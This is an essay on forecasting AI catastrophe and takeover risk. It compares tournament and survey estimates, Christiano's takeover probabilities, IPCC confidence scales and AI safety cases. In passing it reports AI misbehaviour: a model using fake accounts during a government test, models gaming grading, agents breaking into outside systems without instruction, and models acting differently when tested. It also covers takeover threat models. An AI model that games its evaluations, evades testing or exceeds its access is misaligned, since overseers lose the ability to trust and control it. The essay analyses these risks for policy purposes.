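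Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. This method has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some other settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. It assumes that people who think harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions for extinction from AI in their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In any repeat of the tournament, participants could base their guesses about others' forecasts on the published medians.

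The essay gives these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The specialists' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but the specialists disagreed even more among themselves. Their upper quartile is 48 times their lower quartile, and at least a quarter of them gave a figure below the superforecasters' median. An official who decided to trust the AI specialists would still have to choose between very different estimates.

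Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Two people who share their evidence and respect each other's judgement should end up with fairly similar views. These participants had plenty of time to share evidence, so the remaining gap probably reflects different starting assumptions and doubts about the other side's judgement.

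Research on public debates supports the same conclusion. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Opponents disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects defences to keep pace as AI gradually improves, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that there would be no second chance after a failure. More facts about today's models may do little to settle their disagreement.

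### Checking the short-term forecasts

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

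| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who had trusted the groups equally on AI progress should therefore favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 after that result alone. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but this is too high because the outcomes were not independent. One unexpectedly fast advance in language models could have produced all of them.

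Over the full set of questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. If so, the experts' better AI forecasts are weaker evidence of insight than they seem.

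Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the extended trend.

The institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The best forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the worst. Skill may still matter, because the participants were similar in accuracy, which makes any link hard to detect, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. But for now, nobody can use these scores to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

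### What survival would tell us

Waiting for the catastrophe is an even worse way to choose. Suppose that 2100 arrives and AI has not wiped out humanity. A forecaster who had said 0.38% gave this outcome a probability of 99.62%, and one who had said 3% gave it 97%. The evidence favours the first by a factor of:

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

Someone who began by trusting the two forecasters equally would now be 50.7% confident in the first. Favouring that forecaster by 20 to 1 would require more than 110 independent outcomes of this kind, and humanity can observe only one. If the catastrophe did happen, the evidence would favour the other forecaster by about 8 to 1, but no one would be alive to use it.

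The Olympiad result therefore distinguished the two groups far better than decades of human survival could. But it concerns how fast AI improves, and someone who is right about that can still be wrong about whether AI will stay under control.

Forecasters could look for earlier events on which they disagree more. Suppose a pessimist gives a 40% chance that some AI agent will evade its developer's control for a whole week by 2030, and an optimist gives 5%. If it happens, the result favours the pessimist by 8 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the optimist by about 1.6 to 1, which is modest but much more than 1.03 to 1.

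### Surveys of AI researchers

Other researchers have surveyed far more experts, with less discussion. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents expected superintelligence within 30 years of machines reaching roughly human-level intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in later, larger surveys the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047 in 2023.

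The same review leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of predicting human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. The 2047 forecast fits that habit, but 2061 was more than 40 years away when that forecast was published.

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than years of progress do. In the 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and the median was 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. The two wordings gave medians 69 years apart, while the median for tasks had moved only 14 years between the surveys.

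Nearly 2,800 researchers took part in the survey by Grace and colleagues, about 15% of those contacted. Suppose 40% of respondents to a survey with that response rate see at least a 10% chance of extinction. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others agree, to 91%, if all of them do. The extremes are unlikely, but a large number of replies doesn't rule them out, and it can't correct a mistake that most of the field shares.

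### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to improve on one-off surveys with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people over three years. In the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

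Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems that year. By the time he wrote, in November, AI had solved one, 14 years before the deadline. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because good forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. A safety forecast that relies on their dates for dangerous abilities is likely to go out of date sooner than expected.

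In June 2026 the panel returned to a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also describes new questions about METR's time horizon. The answers to these new questions should be especially useful, because the institute can soon score them and see who changes their mind at the right moment.

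Even careful organisers can misreport what their experts think. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each description of AI progress, then reported the average answers as probabilities. If everyone expects 30% of the panel to call progress "rapid" and 70% to call it "moderate", the average answer for "rapid" is 30%, but nobody thinks "rapid" has a 30% chance of winning. The institute revised its report after readers objected. In February 2026 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, made a similar complaint about another round. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's blog post gives a very different account of the results from the full report.

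AI may soon supply many more scored forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a contest that summer, but by so little that it could easily have been luck. However, officials deciding about safety mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how the risk would change if a government required a certain safeguard. About a year before the contest, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. It is now testing them on a computer strategy game, which researchers can replay many times while changing one thing.

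### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They doubt that a forecaster can justify such an estimate in any of the usual ways.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city, and choosing different drivers might change the answer by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. These reference classes give very different answers. Someone who counts species that met a more capable competitor may get a high rate. Someone who counts inventions that people feared would end the world gets zero, but anyone alive to count them would get zero however high the risk had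 been. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that a trend in these deaths would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction. But the trend would describe today's AI, not the systems people worry about.

A forecaster could instead calculate the risk from a theory, but nobody has a suitable one. Some forecasters have guessed how much computation a brain performs and used that figure to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. Even if that guess is right, it doesn't show whether people would lose control of the AI.

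Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on one subject doesn't make her credible on an unrelated one. We wouldn't believe someone who had called many elections correctly if she then announced that aliens would land within a year. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, since people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Finally, they argue that a government owes an explanation to the people burdened by its policies, and that "an expert felt that it was 10%" is a poor explanation.

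The last point seems right, because a number without reasons can't justify an expensive law, but the rest of the argument is open to dispute. One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty can support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about something nobody has observed. They add that anyone who uses the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because domain experts usually forecast worse. In the 2025 check, however, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI.

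A government may also need less precision than the dispute suggests. A safeguard that costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth is worth buying if that chance is above 0.1%, so it would be justified at both 0.38% and 3%. If the safeguard cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and the decision would depend on which forecaster the government trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that the true figure may be far below both medians. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but a government that considers only those policies has in effect assumed that the risk is small.

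### Paul Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. A week later Christiano gave more figures in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026).

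His probabilities are high enough to check against events, unlike most estimates of extinction risk. The last column compares him with an imaginary sceptic who gives each event a 1% chance.

| Event | Christiano's estimate | If it doesn't happen, the sceptic gains by |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | 1.1 to 1, taking 10% |
| Superintelligence within a year, if developers don't slow down | About one in three | 1.5 to 1 |
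| AI takeover within three years, if development goes as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" | 2 to 1 |

A quiet year would therefore be only slight evidence against him. If governments slow AI development, the conditions in the last two rows won't be met and those forecasts can't be scored.

Christiano's views deserve attention. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, gives his words "considerable weight" for such reasons. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking as a private citizen. He wants companies including OpenAI to stop improving their training algorithms for now, which goes against OpenAI's commercial interest, so self-interest is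 unlikely to explain his advice. But he has spent his career on AI safety, and people who do that may be unusually inclined to see danger.

Christiano also has a small public forecasting record. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from 2022, he gave AI less than an 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. They agreed that a gold would be evidence in Yudkowsky's favour by about 2 to 1, and that no gold would be evidence in Christiano's favour by 1.1 to 1. Commenters disagreed over whether the 2025 result met the exact terms, but Yudkowsky was clearly closer. Christiano expected slower progress than occurred, so this record gives no sign that he habitually exaggerates what AI can do. It also gives no evidence about his skill at forecasting takeovers.

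Christiano's estimates combine two judgements of very different quality. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a one in three chance of superintelligence and a 10% chance of takeover imply that superintelligence would lead to takeover about 30% of the time. Christiano can point to measurements to support his forecast of superintelligence. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. He supports the 30% figure with arguments and examples, such as the model that used fake accounts during a British government test. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his explanation that training rewards models for high scores and that they learn to game the grading. This makes takeover more plausible, but nobody has had feedback on how often such behaviour leads to one.

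Reports of the warning sometimes overstated it. According to the subheading of Wells's article, AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said that many people would be reasonably likely to die in a takeover. He had also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of his audience, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half.

His practical advice depends less on the 10% than the headlines suggest. He wants companies to pause work on algorithms until they can protect it from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. He says unsophisticated intruders recently got far enough into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their algorithmic work. Security specialists can investigate that claim now, and a minister who disregards all estimates of the probability of takeover could still act on their findings.

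## Climate assessments: a checkable record and a scale for stating confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, has published projections of global warming since 1990. Enough time has passed to compare the early ones with measured temperatures, so the IPCC is one of the few official bodies whose forecasts anyone can check. It also has standard terms for how probable an outcome is and how good the evidence is, which the official AI reports lack.

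### Scoring the projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections with the warming that followed. Fourteen came from 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the IPCC's first three assessment reports. A projection passed if uncertainty in the data could explain the difference between its warming trend and the measured one, at 95% confidence. Ten of the 17 passed, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

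Every such projection combines a guess about human behaviour with a calculation about physics. People decide how much carbon dioxide and other pollution to emit. Physics determines how far the planet warms in response to the resulting *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance, which scientists measure in watts per square metre. A physicist in 1988 had no special knowledge of the next 30 years of economic growth. Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which compares the warming per unit of forcing in the model and in the real world:

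implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projects 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 1.5. The formula gives 2.2°C for doubled CO₂. If the forcing then rises by only 1.0 and the planet warms by 0.6°C, the projection was 50% too high because the modeller overestimated emissions. The formula still gives 2.2°C, so the model's physics was right.

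On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections passed. The best-known projections to benefit were those made in 1988 by the NASA scientist James Hansen, which featured in testimony to Congress. His middle scenario, which he thought perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. But it also assumed that forcing would rise 27% faster than it did, largely because he expected more methane and halocarbons (industrial gases once common in refrigerators). The scenario therefore overestimated warming per unit of forcing by about 21% (1.54 divided by 1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

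A projection can also pass the first test and fail the second. J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the measured warming but failed on warming per unit of forcing. Like several modellers of the time, he assumed that the air warms fully at once, which ignores the heat that the oceans absorb. He also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so his forcing was too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Only nine of the 17 projections passed both tests. On the blog RealClimate (2019), the researchers who compared the projections called even the success of the most accurate early one, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous".

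All three IPCC projections passed both tests. The 1990 report projected that forcing would rise 55% faster than it actually did. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The 1990 projection scored 0.63 for temperature alone and 0.86 once they allowed for the forcing. The IPCC later included the comparison in its Sixth Assessment Report, as *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, so readers can see the old projections' record in the same report as the new ones.

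In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. "No change" was therefore a reasonable baseline, and extending the cooling trend would have given an even worse forecast. The early climate modellers used theory to correctly predict that the trend would reverse.

The count of 14 out of 17 still makes the record look stronger than it is. Five of the 17 projections come from two papers by Hansen and his colleagues, so they aren't independent successes. A projection also passes more easily when the data are noisy. For example, the temperature score for the IPCC's 2001 projection could be between 0.15 and 0.98. One of the study's four authors works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, although the four published their data and code for others to check. The study also covers only global average temperature, so it gives little reason to trust a projection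 of rainfall in one country.

### Could anyone score AI forecasts this way?

Climate modellers had some advantages that AI forecasters lack. By 1970, physicists had long known that carbon dioxide traps heat. Different groups built their own models, from simple energy calculations to simulations of the air and oceans, so a mistake in one would not necessarily appear in the others. Several organisations keep separate records of global temperature, so researchers can settle by measurement whether the predicted warming happened.

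Scaling laws are the nearest equivalent in AI, because a forecaster who misjudged how much computation training would take can later put in the true figure and check whether the formula predicts the model's loss. There is no such formula for the harm an AI system does.

Checking a forecast also takes time. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 report out of their main count because ten years of data was too little to say much about it. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within about three months. After ten years, nobody would still be using the models the forecast was about, although the forecasting method might still be in use.

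### Likelihood and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the two scales that the IPCC used in its Fifth and Sixth Assessments. One is for likelihood, the probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
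| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may use "about as likely as not" only when they have reason to put the probability near 50%, not when they have no idea what it is.

Authors base their confidence in a finding on two ratings: the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts is low, medium or high. Together these support a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". If many good independent studies agree, confidence is high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to interpret confidence as a probability. For example, a person can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

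Which scale the authors can use depends on how much they know. A likelihood without a stated level of confidence implies that confidence is high or very high. If the authors know only the direction of a change, they should give a level of confidence when they can, but no probability. If they barely understand the process, they should give only their ratings of evidence and agreement. They must also write a "traceable account" of how they reached each key finding, so that readers can trace it back to the research.

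Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. A panel on AI could do this in an afternoon and could publish the spread of estimates as well as the consensus.

### How do the two scales fit together?

In 2013 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, was "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with high confidence, and "very unlikely" above 6°C, with medium confidence. These statements are hard to combine. If the first is right, the chance of a value outside 1.5–4.5°C is at most about a third, so the chance of a value above 6°C is also at most about a third. That limit follows from a high-confidence finding, yet the IPCC had only medium confidence in its statement about values above 6°C.

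Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a solution in 2018 that attaches confidence to the probability statement instead of to the temperature. The IPCC can then have high confidence that the chance of more than 6°C is below a third, and medium confidence that it is below a tenth. Confidence is higher in the first statement because it gives a wider range, which is less likely to be wrong.

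Authors would produce such statements by collecting the probability estimates that fit the research and sorting them by plausibility. If the two most plausible estimates for an event were 2% and 8%, and three less plausible ones were 1%, 15% and 30%, the authors would report 2–8% with medium confidence and 1–30% with high confidence. A government could use the narrow range for a low-stakes decision and the wide one where a mistake would be disastrous.

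*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical critique, argues that the IPCC couldn't carry out this proposal. IPCC authors seldom have a set of estimates that each take account of all the evidence. Scientists have studied climate sensitivity for decades, yet one of the first serious attempts to combine the evidence in this way dates from 2020. Nobody has a principled way to rank the estimates either. If authors used the results of separate studies instead, each result would reflect only part of the evidence, and the output would be "arbitrary numerical ranges".

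The critique looks right about the procedure, and it would apply even more strongly to AI, where the evidence is thinner. But a panel can use part of the proposal without following any procedure or ranking anything. If the probability lies between 2% and 8%, it also lies between 1% and 30%, so nobody can reasonably have less confidence in the wider range.

In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023), the philosopher Corey Dethier asks a more basic question about what the IPCC's probabilities mean. Dethier points out that climate scientists use two kinds of statistics. In classical statistics, a 90% range comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true value 90% of the time over many uses. In Bayesian statistics, it means that the true value has a 90% chance of lying in this particular range, given the evidence and the scientists' starting assumptions.

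The IPCC combines estimates from different studies. For the warming that people had caused by 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave a 90% range of 0.89–1.17°C, a classical one 0.92–1.30°C, and a third 0.94–1.22°C. The IPCC chose 0.8–1.3°C, the smallest range in tenths of a degree that covered all three. It called this range "likely", although 90% would normally count as "very likely". In an earlier assessment, the IPCC had explained a similar downgrade as an allowance for uncertainty that the studies had not accounted for.

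Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is a score for how well a claim fits the evidence, according to the best method the authors have, rather than a frequency or anyone's degree of belief. He thinks the practice is coherent but warns against putting such scores straight into a calculation of costs and benefits. The problem would be different for AI disasters because there are no frequencies to report, so a panel's "unlikely" would almost always summarise its members' beliefs. That is easier to interpret than a mixture of methods, but its reliability would depend entirely on the members' judgement.

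### What readers and authors understand

Most readers don't take the terms as the IPCC intends. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois sentences from the 2007 report. For each one, the volunteers gave the lowest and highest probabilities that they thought the authors could have meant. Some of them could look up the official definitions at any time. This is how often the volunteers' whole range fell within the official one:

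| Term | Official meaning | Without the definitions | With the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

The test was so strict that someone who took "very likely" to mean 85–99% failed it, although most of that range is correct. The researchers had also rewritten four sentences to balance the terms, producing hard-to-follow phrases such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Still, the volunteers' best single guesses also tended to be too close to 50%.

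A later survey in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses, also found that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Most took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. *Lost in translation* reports that Chinese readers' interpretations differ more from the official meanings than British readers' do.

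Printing the numbers next to the words every time is a simple improvement. For the most extreme terms, this doubled the share of readers who understood them correctly. Budescu also recommends changing the ranges to match ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, ranges set this way matched about 40% of readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

IPCC authors also disagree about what the terms mean. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked contributors to the Sixth Assessment what probabilities the phrases stood for. For "likely", half of the answers fell within the official range when the term was paired with high confidence, and 18% did when it was paired with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%.

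The authors who answered seem to treat medium confidence as a reason to move the probability towards 50% and widen the range. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill instead recommend pairing a wider range with more confidence. Both approaches make some sense. An author who doubts the evidence for "very unlikely" may well think the true probability could be higher than 10%. But a reader can't tell whether "very unlikely, medium confidence" already includes that doubt or whether to add it.

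### The intelligence standard

American intelligence agencies face a similar problem, since they often have to judge what a foreign government will do from incomplete reports. Their standard, *ICD 203*, also treats likelihood and confidence separately. It has seven bands of likelihood, which run from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Unlike the IPCC's ranges, they don't overlap. The two systems often give different names to the same probability:

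| Probability | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |
| 97% | Very likely | Almost certain |

An official who reads both kinds of report could easily mistake a 60% chance in one for a 90% chance in the other. An AI panel that used either vocabulary would need to print the numbers to avoid adding to the confusion.

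A study from the National Intelligence University found that senior readers were confused when intelligence analysts put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. According to the study, agencies base the level of confidence mainly on the quality of the sources, but some also consider how many assumptions the analysts made and whether someone may be trying to deceive them. Climate scientists don't need to consider deception, because the atmosphere doesn't behave differently when someone measures it. A confidence scale for AI should account for it, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

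Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes a way to combine an analyst's probability estimate and her confidence in it into one number. She starts from a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in comparable cases, and moves away from it only as far as her confidence in her own reasons allows. In an invented example, coups succeed in 20% of comparable cases, and she thinks this one has a 60% chance of success. She might report 30% if her confidence is low and 50% if it is high. Readers get a single figure they can use, but they can't see how good the evidence was. For AI disasters, there is no agreed base rate to start from.

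### Should AI reports use these scales?

In 2024 a contributor to an online forum for AI safety research proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially in public writing. The terms have survived about 30 years of hostile scrutiny, and AI safety researchers also have to explain probabilities to readers who may be confused or suspicious. One reader suggested putting the number in brackets after each term, which fits Budescu's findings.

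The proposal's author saw that if "virtually certain" means 99% or more, the scale has no term for 99.99%. The same gap at the other end is worse for safety forecasts, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 1% to zero. That label would fit both the CERN group's limit of 2 in 100 million for the RHIC collider and a 0.9% chance of destroying the planet. The IPCC's terms are adequate for most warnings, but they don't separate a reassuring safety forecast from an alarming one, so a safety forecast has to include a number.

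Another objection is that the scale can make judgments look more precise than they are. A reader who knows that "likely" has an official definition may assume that somebody calculated the probability, when the authors only agreed on it in discussion. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, argues that standard terms can give the assessed research "a veneer of completeness and authority". They may also exclude what doesn't fit them. The IPCC's 2007 report did not assess how much rapid changes in polar ice flow might raise sea levels. The authors mentioned the omission, but engineers who planned sea walls from the main figures would have built them too low if the ice had moved quickly.

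Opponents of a finding can also use the vocabulary against it. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence. At the 2021 meeting, Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to "unequivocally" and complained that "dominant" wasn't one of the approved terms. *Uncertainty* describes such objections as a way to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings that were hard to quantify. German delegates pushed for stronger wording, asking why the authors had called something "virtually certain" when they could have stated it as a fact. Companies or governments that dislike a finding about AI could use the same tactics.

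These are good reasons not to invent a probability, but weaker reasons to avoid the confidence scale, because a panel that writes "limited evidence, low agreement" is telling readers not to expect precision. Using a vague word like "may" doesn't avoid the problem either, because readers will still imagine some probability, and different readers will imagine different ones.

### Rewriting the UN panel's sentence

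The UN panel wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Nothing that happens could show this to be wrong. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another, and the sentence improves a good deal if one does so. A version that follows their guidance, with Budescu's numbers added, might read:

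> No developer has a method that reliably limits how often its most capable AI agents disobey instructions. We have high confidence in this finding. If developers keep giving such agents hacking skills and access to networks, it is likely (66–100%) that at least one more agent will break into an outside organisation's systems without being told to and that the incident will be public by the end of 2028. We have medium confidence in this estimate. If safeguards also stay as they were in 2026, such an agent could cause at least 10,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage by the end of 2030. We give no likelihood for this because the evidence is limited and agreement is low.

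The first finding deserves high confidence because it concerns the present state of the field and both official bodies accept it.

The likelihood in the second paragraph comes from a short calculation. The breach of Hugging Face and the four break-ins by Claude models all came to light in 2026. The Claude incidents shared a configuration error, so it is safer to count two causes than five incidents. If new cases arise independently at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in t years is:

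1 − e^(−rt)

At two cases a year, the chance of at least one in 2027 or 2028 is about 98%. If developers halve the rate, the chance is 86%, which is still "likely", but if they cut it to a quarter, the chance is 63%, which is too low for that term. Confidence is only medium because two cases are a tiny sample and companies might fix the problem or keep quiet about it. But the agents are becoming more capable and more common, which could raise the rate.

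No such calculation is possible for the catastrophe. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while Christiano thinks a takeover within three years is roughly 50% likely if development goes as fast as possible. These are different events, but a panel whose members held such different views couldn't agree even on "unlikely". A majority might accept the word, but it would cover both one in a million and 30%.

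If the panel instead wrote "low confidence", which the IPCC reserves for matters of major concern, many readers would think the panel considered a catastrophe unlikely. The ratings for evidence and agreement are harder to misread. They also show that better evidence on how incidents grow into disasters would improve the finding.

The thresholds of 10,000 deaths and $1 trillion are arbitrary, and another panel might choose lower ones. Choosing them before the event matters more than their exact values. At the end of 2028 anyone could check the second paragraph, and at the end of 2030 they could see whether the catastrophe had happened.

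A panel could also copy the climate scientists' method of separating two kinds of error. The number of break-ins depends on how much people use the agents and how often the agents misbehave per hour of use, and a panel could misjudge either. Suppose it forecasts 10 break-ins from a billion hours of running with network access. If there are 20 break-ins in four billion hours, the forecast was half the actual number, but the agents misbehaved half as often per hour as the panel expected. To find this out, the panel would need developers to report those hours, and the search for incidents would have to be equally thorough every year.

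## Combining the evidence and setting the burden of proof

A forecaster may have a scaling law, a set of clean tests and a survey of experts and still not know what to conclude. Engineers usually combine such evidence in a safety case. They have no standard tool for deciding how strong the combined evidence must be before a company or a government acts on it, because that depends partly on which mistakes people most want to avoid.

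### The parts of a safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers also search for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument may fail. An invented safety case for a coding agent that nobody has built yet might include these:

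| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | If next spring's agent has the same limits on network access as this year's, it will not break out of its test network |
| Evidence | This year's agent failed to break out in 3,000 attempts |
| Argument | The limits stopped this year's agent, and they don't depend on how capable the agent is |
| Defeater: the claim may be false | An agent under the same limits broke out at another company |
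| Defeater: the evidence may be worthless | The testers may not have recorded every escape |

An escape at another company would be a reason to think the claim is false, while a gap in the records would only remove support for it. METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk likewise weakened the support for the company's claim without showing it to be false.

Searching for defeaters can change the claim. Barrett and colleagues tried this with an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write their software. DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). But the case covered only use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and reviewers had taken "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of damage,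 while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team couldn't fix these problems, so it changed the question to whether RobotCorp should pay for better controls and more evidence, and left the decision to deploy the agent for later.

A safety case can also seem stronger than it is. Its writers may have made it seem coherent by leaving out inconvenient facts, and AI tools can now write a convincing one that nobody understands. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the person who signs the decision to explain the case in her own words, predict how it would change if one piece of evidence weakened, and list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

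AI products raise a further difficulty because they change over time. Lee and colleagues point out that a product may depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. A safety case for AI needs to list the changes that would invalidate it.

### When two lines of evidence share an assumption

Suppose 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones take a test. All the safe ones pass, and so do 20 of the unsafe ones. A system that passes then has a 100 in 120 chance of being safe, or about 83%. The systems that passed then take a second, equally accurate test. If the two tests miss unsafe systems for unrelated reasons, only four of the 20 unsafe systems pass again, and the chance that a system with two passes is safe rises to about 96%.

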